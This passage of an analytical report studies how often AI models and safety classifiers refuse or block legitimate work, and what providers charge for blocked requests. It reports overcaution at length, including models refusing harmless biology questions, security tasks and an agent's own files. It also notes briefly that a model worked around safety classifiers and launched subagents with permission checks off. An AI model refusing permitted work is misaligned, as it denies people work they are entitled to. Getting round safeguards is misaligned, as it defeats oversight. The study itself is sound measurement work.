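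The refusal rate also varied by task. Across Anthropic's four models, the refusal rate on harmless proteins was 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% for designing an enzyme. Biologists who do different work could therefore give honest but very different accounts of the same model.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, all from 2024, on 2,390 real prompts that students had sent while defending computer systems in a US college competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, and up to 43.8% when the task was hardening a system against attack. These figures count vague answers as refusals, so they are higher than a count of blocks would be.

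The models refused students more often when they explained that they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Removing the explanation from the first group lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the explanation seems to have made refusal more likely. This is one reason to verify a customer's identity outside the conversation instead of asking the customer to state it in the prompt.

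### Whole tasks instead of single prompts

For agents, the share of tasks that include a refusal is often a more useful measure than the share of requests refused. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) simulated work such as handling company files and finances, with an average of 14.7 turns per task. It counted an over-refusal when an agent impaired a permitted task by needlessly declining or restricting it. The preliminary rates were 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

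Many of these simulations include someone trying to manipulate the agent, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work. It is also unclear which tasks the rates are percentages of. Asif and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of harmless tasks and over-refused 10%. These add up to 107%, so they can't be percentages of the same set of tasks.

The highest rates come from security work. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to find and exploit weaknesses in 13 Android apps. Refusals occurred in 25.0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of runs with Opus 5, although the researchers had Anthropic's verified access for cybersecurity. They saw no refusals in the available transcripts of agents using OpenAI's models or the open-weights model GLM-5.2.

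The refusal ended 51 of the 66 affected Claude runs. Eleven of the 66 still produced a working exploit, in some cases because the agent had saved it before the refusal. The tasks asked for working attacks, so the study is a good test of verified access, but it is a poor guide to everyday programming.

By contrast, *SkillShield* (2026) found no safety refusals when it gave six models 731 ordinary software tasks with five existing sets of protective instructions. However, the study sent only one request per task and did not let the models carry out the work. An agent that opens hundreds of files has many more chances to encounter something suspicious.

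Customers can also cause refusals with their own instructions. The same researchers added security rules they had derived from earlier failures, and with one set Qwen3 refused 16.3% of the harmless tasks. It therefore makes sense for a business that sees many refusals to check its own prompt first.

Benchmarks of general ability may hide refusals because they are designed to measure something else. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks, reports that in April 2026 Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the agent's own files for possibly malicious code and refused to edit them, which prevented any progress. A note was then added to every agent's instructions explaining that the files were its own. This was reasonable for comparing research skill, but the final scores don't reflect how the model behaves without the note.

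Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), by contrast, left Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 switched on when they tested 12 coding agents in *Permission Denied*, reasoning that an organisation would actually use this setup. Their score for "Fable 5" therefore includes some answers from Opus. That is the right score for a buyer comparing products, but it does not show how often a request was blocked and then handled well by Opus.

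### The 120-question test

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a June 2026 test of Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Independent testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, sent each one separately through Claude Code, and asked for only the letter of the answer. They gave Opus 4.8 the same questions as a control.

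Fable's classifier blocked 43 questions, or 36%. Opus answered all 120.

| Subject | Why the testers chose it | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Harmless, but close to a guarded subject | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless, but close to a guarded subject | 9 of 15 |
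| College medicine | Harmless, but close to a guarded subject | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | Guarded subject | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Guarded subject | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The classifier blocked a larger share of school biology questions than of virology questions, though virology is presumably the greater concern. This suggests that it reacted to biology in general and did little to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus, so these blocks followed its rule at the time. They were still over-refusals in the ordinary sense, because a reasonable policy against biological weapons doesn't need to block questions about giraffe evolution.

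The overall rate of 36% depends heavily on the choice of subjects, so the results by subject are more informative. The rate was 71% across biology, chemistry and medicine, and zero across mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

These figures are also rough, because the testers used only 15 questions and did not choose them at random. Even zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, someone who sends thousands of legitimate requests a day would have more than a hundred of them blocked.

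Claude Code adds its own text to every request, and such text has triggered Fable's biology classifier before. The added text may have pushed some borderline questions over the threshold, but it can't explain the whole result, since the mathematics questions went through with the same additions. The zero for computer security covers only exam questions, so it doesn't show how the classifier treats requests to inspect or repair code.

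Claude Code returned an error for each blocked question, so the customer got no answer. With a working fallback, Opus would presumably have answered all 43, as it did in the control. For a single exam question, the switch to Opus would have made little difference to the customer. The testers warn that in a larger job with several agents, one of these errors could halt the main session.

The test results apply to the June version of the biology classifier, before Anthropic narrowed it. The exam questions are public and short, so anyone could cheaply rerun the test after each update to check whether the classifier allows school biology questions.

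### What the providers report

According to Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is based on early data and counts every trigger, whether or not the block was a mistake. The announcement doesn't define a session or give the typical number of requests in one.

An average like this can be low even when one group is blocked constantly. If biologists started 4% of all sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5%, as long as fallbacks were rare for everyone else.

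The 5% figure is also easy to misread as a share of requests rather than sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's system card on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a share of the reader's "natural set of queries". If Anthropic blocked 5% of requests, independently of one another, 99.4% of sessions with 100 requests would include at least one block. The reviewer had not yet set off the classifiers, except when Fable refused to discuss its own system card.

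Independent testers saw fallbacks more often than Anthropic's average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of tasks in an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure because benchmarks contain far more science than most people's daily work.

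Anthropic published a much smaller number for its restriction on helping to develop rival AI models. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the system card, which Claburn quotes.

If nearly all of the affected traffic (0.03% of the total) came from 0.1% of organisations, and they each sent an average amount, the restriction would affect about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Organisations that build AI models probably send more than average, which would lower that share. Even so, a restriction that affects so little of the total traffic could be a daily obstacle for a few customers.

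Reports on newer models are less specific. In its current help page for Fable models, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the models can assist with routine security tasks. It also says that biology, distillation and AI development had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

The summaries of the companies' system cards mostly describe refusals by the models themselves. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It found that Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, refused malicious requests in Claude Code's cybersecurity tests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a fall in unnecessary refusals, likewise without giving a rate. Customers can't use these reports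 to estimate how often a classifier will interrupt a week's work.

### From requests to sessions

Even a very low block rate per request can matter in a long session. If each request had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, the rate in Anthropic's December 2025 trial, about 4.9% of 100-request sessions would have at least one block (1 − 0.9995^100), as would about 22% of 500-request sessions.

This matches Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions" only by coincidence. The 0.05% came from a different model with narrower checks, and Fable's sessions surely vary a lot in length.

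The calculation also assumes that each request's chance of being blocked is independent of the others. But blocks cluster, because the text that triggered one often stays in the session's history. Model refusals also repeat. When Jordan sent refused but harmless prompts to Opus 5 four more times, only about one in ten got a mixture of refusals and answers.

Earlier refusals can make a model refuse unrelated work. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in an agent's history and then gave it ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks with no refusals in its history and 14.8% of them with 20. The effect was much weaker in some other models, and the paper tested only open-weights models, so the finding may not apply to Claude or GPT.

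The same block rate can affect more or fewer sessions depending on how the blocks cluster. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 sessions of 100 requests each would produce 500 blocks. If each block hit a different session, 500 sessions would be affected, or 5%. If the blocks came in runs of ten, each within a single session, only 50 sessions would be affected, or 0.5%.

At this average block rate, the chance of at least one block in 100 requests therefore could not be much higher than 4.9%, whatever the pattern of blocks. But the rate is an average across all customers. If a security engineer's requests were blocked 20 times as often, at 1% each, and the blocks were independent, the engineer would have a 63% chance of at least one block in 100 requests.

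An agent's two-hundredth request may also be more likely to trigger a block than its second, even if the agent is doing the same kind of work, because the history that the classifiers read keeps growing.

The share of sessions with a block doesn't determine the share of requests blocked. If sessions average 20 requests and 5% of sessions have a block, the provider blocks 0.25% of requests when each affected session has one block, and 2.5% when each has ten. Anthropic's launch figure is consistent with either rate, and the difference matters a great deal to a customer whose software keeps retrying.

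### Why most flags can be wrong

Classifiers that look for malicious requests face the same problem as OpenAI's misalignment monitor: when the target is rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and mistakenly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Among 10 million requests, the results would be:

| | Requests | Flagged |
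|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

The classifier flags about 10,100 requests, of which only 99 are malicious. About 99% of its flags are wrong, even though it lets 99.9% of legitimate requests through.

The share of flags that are correct depends mainly on how rare malicious requests are. If one request in 1,000 were malicious and the provider mistakenly flagged about 0.1% of legitimate requests, about half of the flags would be correct. If only one in 100,000 were malicious, the provider would have to cut mistaken flags to about 0.001% of legitimate requests to keep the same share. Outsiders don't know what share of requests is malicious, and it probably differs greatly between subjects. It may also change within a day if one attacker starts sending thousands of variations of a request.

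The phrase "false-positive rate" can therefore be misread. In statistics it means the share of legitimate requests that the classifier flags, which is 0.1% in the example. A customer who hears that a category has a low false-positive rate may assume that most of its blocks are correct, when almost all of them could be mistakes. Anthropic's statement about its three lowest categories doesn't rule this out. If most of the customers who pay a charge for blocked requests had made legitimate requests, it would be misleading to defend the charge by saying that few legitimate requests are blocked.

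A classifier can be well made and worth keeping on even if 99% of its blocks affect innocent people. The one in the example blocks 99 of 100 malicious requests and one in 1,000 legitimate ones, which may be justified if the harm prevented is great enough.

### What would settle the rate

The existing figures don't support a single ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 had similar results on OR-Bench-Hard, at 19.3% for Gemini's written refusals and 23.6% for Opus's refusals and blocks combined. On the harmless biology prompts in Weidener and colleagues' study, Gemini refused 3.8% and every Anthropic model refused at least 32%. The two studies tested different Anthropic models, but the subject of the prompts probably explains much of the difference in results. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could misjudge how often a model would refuse the other kind of work.

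The figures also mix written refusals with classifier blocks, and intended blocks with accidental ones. Some count prompts, while others count sessions or whole tasks. Anthropic has changed its classifiers since several of the tests, so even two measurements of Fable 5 may have tested different systems.

The most useful missing evidence is a random sample of real blocks. Reviewers outside the team that built the classifier could label each block as harmful, inside the deliberate margin, or outside anything the classifier should catch. A sample of 1,000 blocks would give the share in each group to within about three percentage points. The reviewers would sometimes have to guess a customer's purpose, so they should report how often they disagreed.

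To show how often legitimate requests are blocked, a provider would have to publish the total number of requests and blocks in each category, as well as how many of those blocks were mistaken. It should count the first block in a session separately from any repeats, and give the share of sessions with a block, broken down by session length. The figures would be more useful if they also showed how unevenly blocks are distributed among customers, for example by giving the share who are blocked in more than a tenth of their sessions.

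Anthropic has much of the data needed to measure how often it blocks legitimate requests. Since the launch of Fable 5, it has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. It also already publishes per-request rates for some rare events. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or started subagents with permission checks turned off, in under 0.01% of monitored completions. Counting blocks should be easier than finding those cases, since the classifier records each block it makes.

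Publishing the share of legitimate requests that are blocked would probably give attackers little help, because they can already learn whether a request is blocked by sending it. Providers have a much stronger reason to withhold the share of harmful requests that get through, since detailed rates could help attackers find the category with the weakest checks.

Customers could gather some of the evidence themselves. Anthropic's API labels each classifier block, so a business can use its logs to calculate the share of its requests that were blocked. Several businesses in the same field could pool their counts without sharing the prompts. These counts would come from real work, but they would cover only participating customers, and those with the most blocks would be the most eager to join.

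Researchers can also use ordinary logs to measure how refusals affect users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat records to compare nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models that could be measured precisely, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue using the chatbot. The analysis costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. It would work less well for a classifier that always blocks the same text, which would leave no answered requests to compare with the blocked ones.

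Repeated tests with fixed questions would also help, though they wouldn't measure how often requests are blocked in real traffic. A provider could run the same harmless biology questions, security repairs and long coding tasks before and after each update, and publish how many the classifier stopped. It could also report each version's results on a set of harmful requests without releasing the prompts, as Weidener and colleagues did with the 15 requests that every model should refuse.

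## What providers charge for blocked requests, and whether charging deters abuse

When a safety check blocks a request, the customer may pay nothing, the usual price of the text they sent, or a fixed fee, depending on the provider. Anthropic's charge also depends on the date and subject of the request. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company stopped charging in June for requests it blocked before any output, then started charging again in September for three categories of block. Anthropic says the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

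The charge for a blocked request is usually a few cents. This makes bulk probing slightly more expensive, but an honest customer in a long session often pays more for one blocked request than an attacker pays for one short probe.

### The rules by provider

Anthropic applies the same billing rules wherever customers buy Claude, including through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which are cloud services that offer several companies' models. Other products on these services come under their sellers' terms, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon's filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails.

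xAI, the maker of Grok, now also uses the name SpaceXAI. According to SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, the company charges a 5-cent fee for each request that its system judges to violate the usage guidelines, if it catches the violation before the model starts to generate. The fee applies in the Responses API, one of its interfaces. Otherwise, SpaceXAI still charges for the generation.

OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, waives the token charge for some empty or failed answers under a policy it calls "zero completion insurance". Whether an answer qualifies depends on its finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped.

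| Provider | Date of the rule | Block before output | Block partway through the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Apparently charged | Customer pays for output up to the block |
| Anthropic | 2 June 2026 | Free on Anthropic's own API | Customer pays for input and output so far |
| Anthropic | 24 September 2026 | Customer pays for input in `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`; free in other categories | Customer pays for input and output so far |
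| SpaceXAI | As of October 2026 | 5-cent fee in the Responses API | Customer pays for the generation |
| OpenRouter | As of November 2026 | Free if the finish reason is blank or an error; no mention of refusals | Unclear if the finish reason is an error; otherwise charged |

OpenRouter's insurance probably doesn't cover most safety blocks. It applies when the stop reason is blank or an error, but Anthropic marks a block as "refusal", so the block would be covered only if OpenRouter translated that label into a blank or an error. Even when the insurance applies, the customer may still pay for web searches or extracting text from a PDF.

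Anthropic charges for mid-stream blocks in every category, including cybersecurity. If it stops an engineer's repair after Fable 5.2 has generated 3,000 tokens, the engineer pays 12 cents for the output, plus the cost of the input. Anthropic tells customers who have no fallback to discard the partial answer, but they still pay for it.

With server-side fallback, a customer who streams the answer gets some value from the partial text, because the second model continues from it. A customer who waits for the whole answer pays for both attempts, including output they never received. Anthropic could reasonably waive the charge for output that it neither delivers nor passes to the next model, even though it used computing power to generate that text.

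### Anthropic's changes in 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic told customers that they would pay for output tokens generated before a refusal. On 2 June 2026, a week before it released Fable 5, it announced that API customers were "no longer billed" for refusals without any output. The wording implies that they had been paying for the input until then.

In its June rules, Anthropic wrote that it would not charge for requests refused before output or count them against rate limits. A customer who set up fallback paid only for the model that answered, unless the first model had already generated part of an answer.

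On 24 September, after 16 weeks, Anthropic announced that it was "resuming billing" for pre-output blocks for biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It charges for these at the blocking model's normal rates. Pre-output blocks for cybersecurity or general harms, and those with no named category, remain free.

By November, Anthropic was also counting every refused request against the customer's rate limits, whether or not it charged for the request. The September announcement doesn't mention this change, so it is unclear when it took effect. A business close to its limit may lose more from this rule than from the charge, because blocked retries can delay its other requests.

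Two earlier changes reduced the effect of the September decision. Anthropic had narrowed its biology classifier in August, so the classifier was blocking fewer harmless questions by the time charging began. On 1 September, Anthropic had also cut the price of cached input from $1 per million tokens on Fable 5 to 25 cents on Fable 5.1, so a blocked request with 200,000 cached tokens cost about 5 cents on the newer model instead of 20.

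According to a notice on Anthropic's help page, the narrower biology classifier reached Claude's own apps and platform on 6 August, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry "to follow". The billing change took effect on every platform in September, but the notice was still there in November. If it is up to date, customers on those other clouds, such as a hospital that uses Fable through Bedrock, could be paying for blocks by the older, wider classifier.

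### Few mistakes, or a low rate of mistakes

Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that it charges in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", but on its help page it says that these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. A rate is a share of some total, whereas a volume is the number of mistakes, which can be low simply because few requests trigger the category.

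When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that its restriction on developing rival models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 of every 10 million requests. Even if all 3,000 were blocked by mistake, Anthropic could fairly call the volume low, but every customer charged for a blocked request would have paid for Anthropic's error.

To judge whether the charge is fair, a customer would need to know what share of the blocked requests they paid for were legitimate. Anthropic doesn't publish this figure with either explanation. A low false-positive rate isn't enough to judge by, because when malicious requests are rare, most blocked requests can still be legitimate.

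The problem is worse in biology, where Anthropic blocks some questions deliberately. If it counts only unintended blocks as false positives, a toxicologist can pay for blocked questions every day without the company counting any of those blocks as mistakes.

Anthropic's charging rule partly accounts for mistaken blocks. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and it doesn't charge for pre-output blocks there. It also says it may change the list of charged categories as it measures its classifiers further. But the same reasoning would support free pre-output blocks for dual-use biology, where Anthropic knows it is stopping legitimate work.

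### What the fallback credit covers

A customer whose request is blocked can often get an answer from another model, but that model has to process the conversation again because it can't use the first model's prompt cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing text in a new cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes, or twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. Reading text already in an Opus model's cache costs a tenth of the normal input price.

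Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes how the company refunds most of the difference. The blocked response includes a coded voucher. The customer's software sends it with the retry, and Anthropic charges for the conversation history as though the second model had already stored it.

Take the coding session from the first section, with 100,000 tokens of cached history, 2,000 new tokens and 500 tokens of output. If nothing blocks the step, it costs 6 cents on Fable 5.2. Suppose instead that the biology classifier blocks it before any output and the session continues on Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens:

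| Charge | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt on Fable 5.2 | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Old history on Opus 5 | 62.5 cents | 5 cents |
| New input on Opus 5 | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Output from Opus 5 | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Total | 69 cents | 11.5 cents |

The credit removes most of the extra cost, but the customer still pays almost twice as much as for an unblocked step. If the cybersecurity classifier had blocked the request instead, the first attempt would have been free. The total would have been 7.5 cents, because the fallback for cybersecurity, Opus 4.8, has the same prices as Opus 5.

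Even 7.5 cents is more than the 6 cents that the original step cost on Fable. Opus 5 has lower list prices than Fable 5.2, but its cached tokens cost 50 cents per million, versus 20 cents for Fable. Since a long session consists mostly of cached history, the weaker model can cost more per step, and the credit doesn't cover the difference.

The credit also doesn't cover returning to Fable, because Anthropic gives it only for moving from the model that refused to an approved fallback model. If Fable's cache has expired by then, the customer pays the full cost of storing the 102,000 input tokens again, about $1.02.

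#### What it leaves out

Server-side fallback and Anthropic's software libraries apply the credit automatically. Developers who write their own retry have to opt in on the original request, before they know whether a classifier will block it. If it is blocked, they have five minutes to use the credit. If an agent stops overnight and its owner doesn't notice until morning, the credit will have expired.

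The retry must also contain exactly the same conversation and instructions as the blocked request. The only permitted addition is the first model's partial answer, if there was one. The credit lowers the cost of switching models, but customers can't use it if they remove the passage that triggered the classifier. If they delete an early passage and stay on Fable, they have to pay again to process everything after it.

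The credit applies only to text that the first model had cached. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which sets out Amazon's terms from June, says there is no voucher if the original request read nothing from the cache. Suppose a researcher sends Fable 5.2 a new 200,000-token report on a virus without using caching, and the biology classifier blocks it before output. The input costs $1.60. Sending the report to Opus 5 costs another $1, so the researcher pays $2.60 for input that would have cost $1 with Opus from the start.

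Anthropic gives no credit for batch jobs or for refusals by Haiku 5.5. Customers can also lose the credit when Anthropic's servers ran a tool, such as a web search, before the block. To use the credit in that case, the second model must continue the partial answer so that the tool doesn't run again. If the request requires a fixed output format, the model can't continue the answer, so the customer loses the credit and pays to run the tool a second time.

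Most of these gaps involve small sums or unusual requests. The five-minute limit and the ban on editing matter more, because they affect customers who need time to find out what went wrong. Anthropic could extend the credit to a retry on the same model with the flagged passage removed. It would need to limit this to stop people from using the credit for repeated probing, but it could start with the categories in which it already doesn't charge for blocked requests.

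### Costs that providers absorb

The fallback credit reduces Anthropic's revenue and also uses extra computing power. Opus has no stored copy of the conversation, so it has to process the history from scratch, while the customer pays only the cache-read price. Anthropic also bears the cost of any processing it does before blocking a cybersecurity request without charge.

OpenRouter can lose money on empty answers because it waives its customers' charges even when the model's provider bills it. When OpenRouter extended this waiver to all its models in March 2025, it projected that customers would save more than $18,000 a week, or nearly $1 million a year (*Never Pay for Empty AI Responses Again*, 2025). The estimate covers empty and failed answers, not the cost of refunding safety blocks.

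The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's figure of about 20% is a share of the computing used for the inference being monitored (running a model to generate output). In August 2026 the monitoring covered training and tests that used tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as all use of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The company did not say how much of its total computing went to the monitored inference. If it had been a tenth, monitoring would have added about 2% to the total.

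An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Register* that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI said this before it released Astra and extended a similar system to customers' agents, so the statement doesn't show who pays for monitoring customers' work today.

Such a promise would be hard to check anyway, because OpenAI can recover the cost of monitoring without a separate charge, by setting a higher price per token or making a planned price cut smaller. Customers would then share the cost whether or not the checks ever stopped them, which is easier to defend than charging only those whose requests a classifier blocks.

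### Whether the charge deters attackers

Some attackers send thousands of variations of a dangerous request, and Anthropic's argument for charging starts from this problem. Under the June rules, requests blocked before output were free and didn't count against rate limits, so neither price nor those limits stopped attackers from sending more.

The charge ends this free testing in three categories, but it is small. The table gives the cost of one pre-output block in a charged category, excluding the extra cost of caching new text. The Fable 5.2 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

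| Model | 2,000-token probe | 200,000-token session, not cached | 200,000-token session, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2 cents | $2.00 | 20 cents |
| Fable 5.1 | 2 cents | $2.00 | 5 cents |
| Fable 5.2 | 1.6 cents | $1.60 | 4 cents |

Sending 10,000 short probes to Fable 5.2 costs $160, which might discourage a bored student. Sending a million costs $16,000, which would discourage many hobbyists but wouldn't stop a state weapons programme or a well-funded criminal group.

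The charge depends on the amount of text and the model's prices, not on how suspicious the request is. In the enterprise case study described earlier, the average Claude Code request had about 480,000 input tokens. A blocked request of that size on Fable 5.2 would cost 9.6 cents if the whole history were cached, six times as much as an attacker's short probe. If the cache had expired, the request would cost at least $3.84. An attacker can keep costs down by sending short prompts, but a coding agent needs its history to continue the task.

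A charge discourages a purely profit-seeking attacker only if the expected cost of the attempts exceeds the expected gain. If an attacker needs *N* attempts to succeed, each blocked attempt costs *c*, and success is worth *V*, the charge alone is enough when

*N* × *c* > *V*.

In an invented example, a successful bypass takes 10,000 attempts and is worth $10,000 to the attacker. To make the attack unprofitable, the provider would have to charge more than $1 per attempt, over 60 times the price of a 2,000-token probe on Fable 5.2. A lower charge might deter an attacker who has other costs. But a charge high enough to stop a valuable attack would be a heavy expense for a biologist whose legitimate questions the classifier blocks.

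The charge also does little to deter distillation, because someone training a model on Claude's answers already pays for a great many of them. Suppose they send a million requests to Fable 5.2, each with 2,000 tokens of input, and receive 2,000 tokens of output for each of the 90% that succeed. The successful requests cost $86,400. Charging for the 100,000 blocked requests adds $1,600, less than 2% of the total.

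Ordinary software can run up the same charge by accident. A prompt with a field called "reasoning" can trigger the classifier that protects the model's internal reasoning. If a company sent 50,000 such requests of 2,000 tokens each to Fable 5.2 and the classifier blocked them all before output, the company would pay $800. It might not notice at first, because Anthropic's API reports each block as a successful response. This mistake could look much like a large-scale attack from the billing record alone.

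#### Comparing a token charge with a fixed fee

SpaceXAI's 5-cent fee makes short probes more expensive. On Grok 4.7, the input for a 2,000-token request normally costs 0.4 cents, so the fee is more than 12 times as high. The price list doesn't specify whether the fee replaces the input charge or is added to it, but 10,000 blocked probes would cost at least $500, about three times as much as on Fable 5.2.

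A fixed fee therefore deters bulk probing better, but it is harsher when the classifier is wrong. SpaceXAI lists no exception for mistaken blocks or for subjects where mistakes are common. If an agent retries the same harmless request 20 times, its owner could owe $1 in fees without ever having seen the request.

Who pays most of the fees depends on how much probing there is. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, a fairly accurate classifier flagged about 10,100, of which only 99 were malicious. At 5 cents each, legitimate customers would pay about $500 of the $505 in fees. If one attacker then added 100,000 dangerous variations and the classifier caught 99% of them, the attacker would pay about 90% of the new total. A charge is easier to justify in categories where most blocks come from bulk attacks, but Anthropic's September announcement includes no evidence that they do.

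#### Better ways to target bulk probing

The rate limits restrict large-scale abuse more directly than the charge does. A rich attacker can easily pay $160, but can't send unlimited requests from one account if blocked ones count against its limit. However, the limit also slows honest customers whose agents retry blocked requests.

Account-level enforcement can respond to a pattern of behaviour. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business identify the end customer behind each API request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without cutting off the whole business. For someone who sends hundreds of disguised weapons questions, a restriction or ban is more suitable than a charge of a cent or two per question, provided that Anthropic can tell that person from a persistent researcher.

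Anthropic's decision not to charge for blocked cybersecurity requests also weakens the case for charging elsewhere. Cybersecurity is where researchers found the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, so Anthropic has good reason to worry about probing there. It still allows free attempts, presumably because a charge would fall on too many legitimate users. It must believe its other defences are enough without the charge, at least for now.

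To test whether the charge deters abuse, Anthropic could count the accounts that sent long runs of similar blocked requests before and after 24 September. It could then compare the change in the charged categories with the change in cybersecurity, where pre-output blocks stayed free. A larger fall in the charged categories would suggest that the charge had discouraged some probing. The comparison would need care, because Anthropic changed its classifiers and released new models during the same period, and attackers might have moved to other accounts.

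The monthly allowance suggested earlier would keep most of the deterrent. If Anthropic waived the charge for an account's first 100 blocks each month, someone sending 10,000 short probes from one account on Fable 5.2 would pay $158.40 instead of $160. A customer with 20 mistaken blocks would pay nothing for them.

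## What an interrupted session costs and how to measure it

When a safety check interrupts a long session, the token cost is often the smallest part of the loss. In the example below, one block adds 19 cents to the token bill if the work moves to another model with Anthropic's credit, and $5.38 if the agent has to start again. Twenty minutes of a programmer's time costs more than either. A customer can calculate most of the token cost from logs, but has to measure the lost time separately.

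### The parts of the loss

| Part of the loss | What to count |
|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | Tokens the provider charges for in the request it stopped |
| Repeated work | Tokens spent on earlier steps that the agent has to do again |
| Rebuilt context | The cost of processing and storing the history again |
| Weaker results | Extra attempts and corrections after a switch to another model |
| Staff time | Minutes spent finding the problem and restarting the agent |
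| Delay | Hours until the work is back where it was, and what the wait cost |

The first three parts appear on the provider's bill, mixed in with ordinary use. The customer has to work out the other three.

How much work the agent repeats depends on what is left after the block. A coding agent's edits are usually still on disk, but the customer may lose the conversation, which records what the agent learned from the files and which fixes it had ruled out. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, written for older models, refusals would continue until developers removed or rephrased the turn that triggered them, or cleared the history. Clearing the history is the simplest option, but it discards the most context.

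The loss from weaker results depends on the original model and its fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5, the fallback for biology requests, as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. A Fable 5 customer might therefore have lost little from the switch, or even gained. The loss is probably greater for Fable 5.2 customers, and for cybersecurity requests, which go to the older Opus 4.8.

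One way to price a weaker model is by what it costs to get an equally good result from it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares costs on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether AI-written code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5, which has half the list price for fresh input and output, averaged $12.82 at its "Max" setting for nearly the same score. The comparison shows that a model with a lower price per token can cost more per finished task, although Opus 5.5 is not one of the models Anthropic falls back to.

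Delay can range from seconds to a whole night. With server-side fallback, the customer waits for the first attempt to fail before the second model starts. An unattended agent without fallback may wait until someone notices. Anthropic says that in Managed Agents, a service where it runs the agent as well as the model, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. The service's fee of 8 cents per session-hour applies only while a session is running, according to Anthropic's pricing page. A customer whose session sits idle overnight therefore doesn't pay this fee for those hours, but the work may still be eight hours late.

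### A block at step 61

Suppose an agent has finished 60 steps of a coding task on Fable 5.2. Each step added about 2,500 tokens of files and test results, plus 833 tokens of the model's output, so the history is 200,000 tokens long. At step 61 the agent starts to generate a 5,000-token file, and a classifier stops it after 4,000 tokens.

The first 60 steps cost $5.18:

- $2.00 to store the 200,000 tokens of history in the cache as it grew
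- $2.00 for 50,000 tokens of output
- $1.18 to reread the history at every step, 5.9 million cached tokens in all

This is close to the $6.72 average that Franzen reports for a FrontierCode task. Real sessions can cost much more. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) priced ten days of one developer's Claude Code records and found an average of 26 cents a turn on Fable 5.1. Sixty such turns would cost $15.60, or about $12.50 at Fable 5.2's prices, which are 20% lower.

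The blocked attempt costs 4 cents for reading the history and 16 cents for the 4,000 tokens of output, or 20 cents in total. The customer still has to get the file finished some other way.

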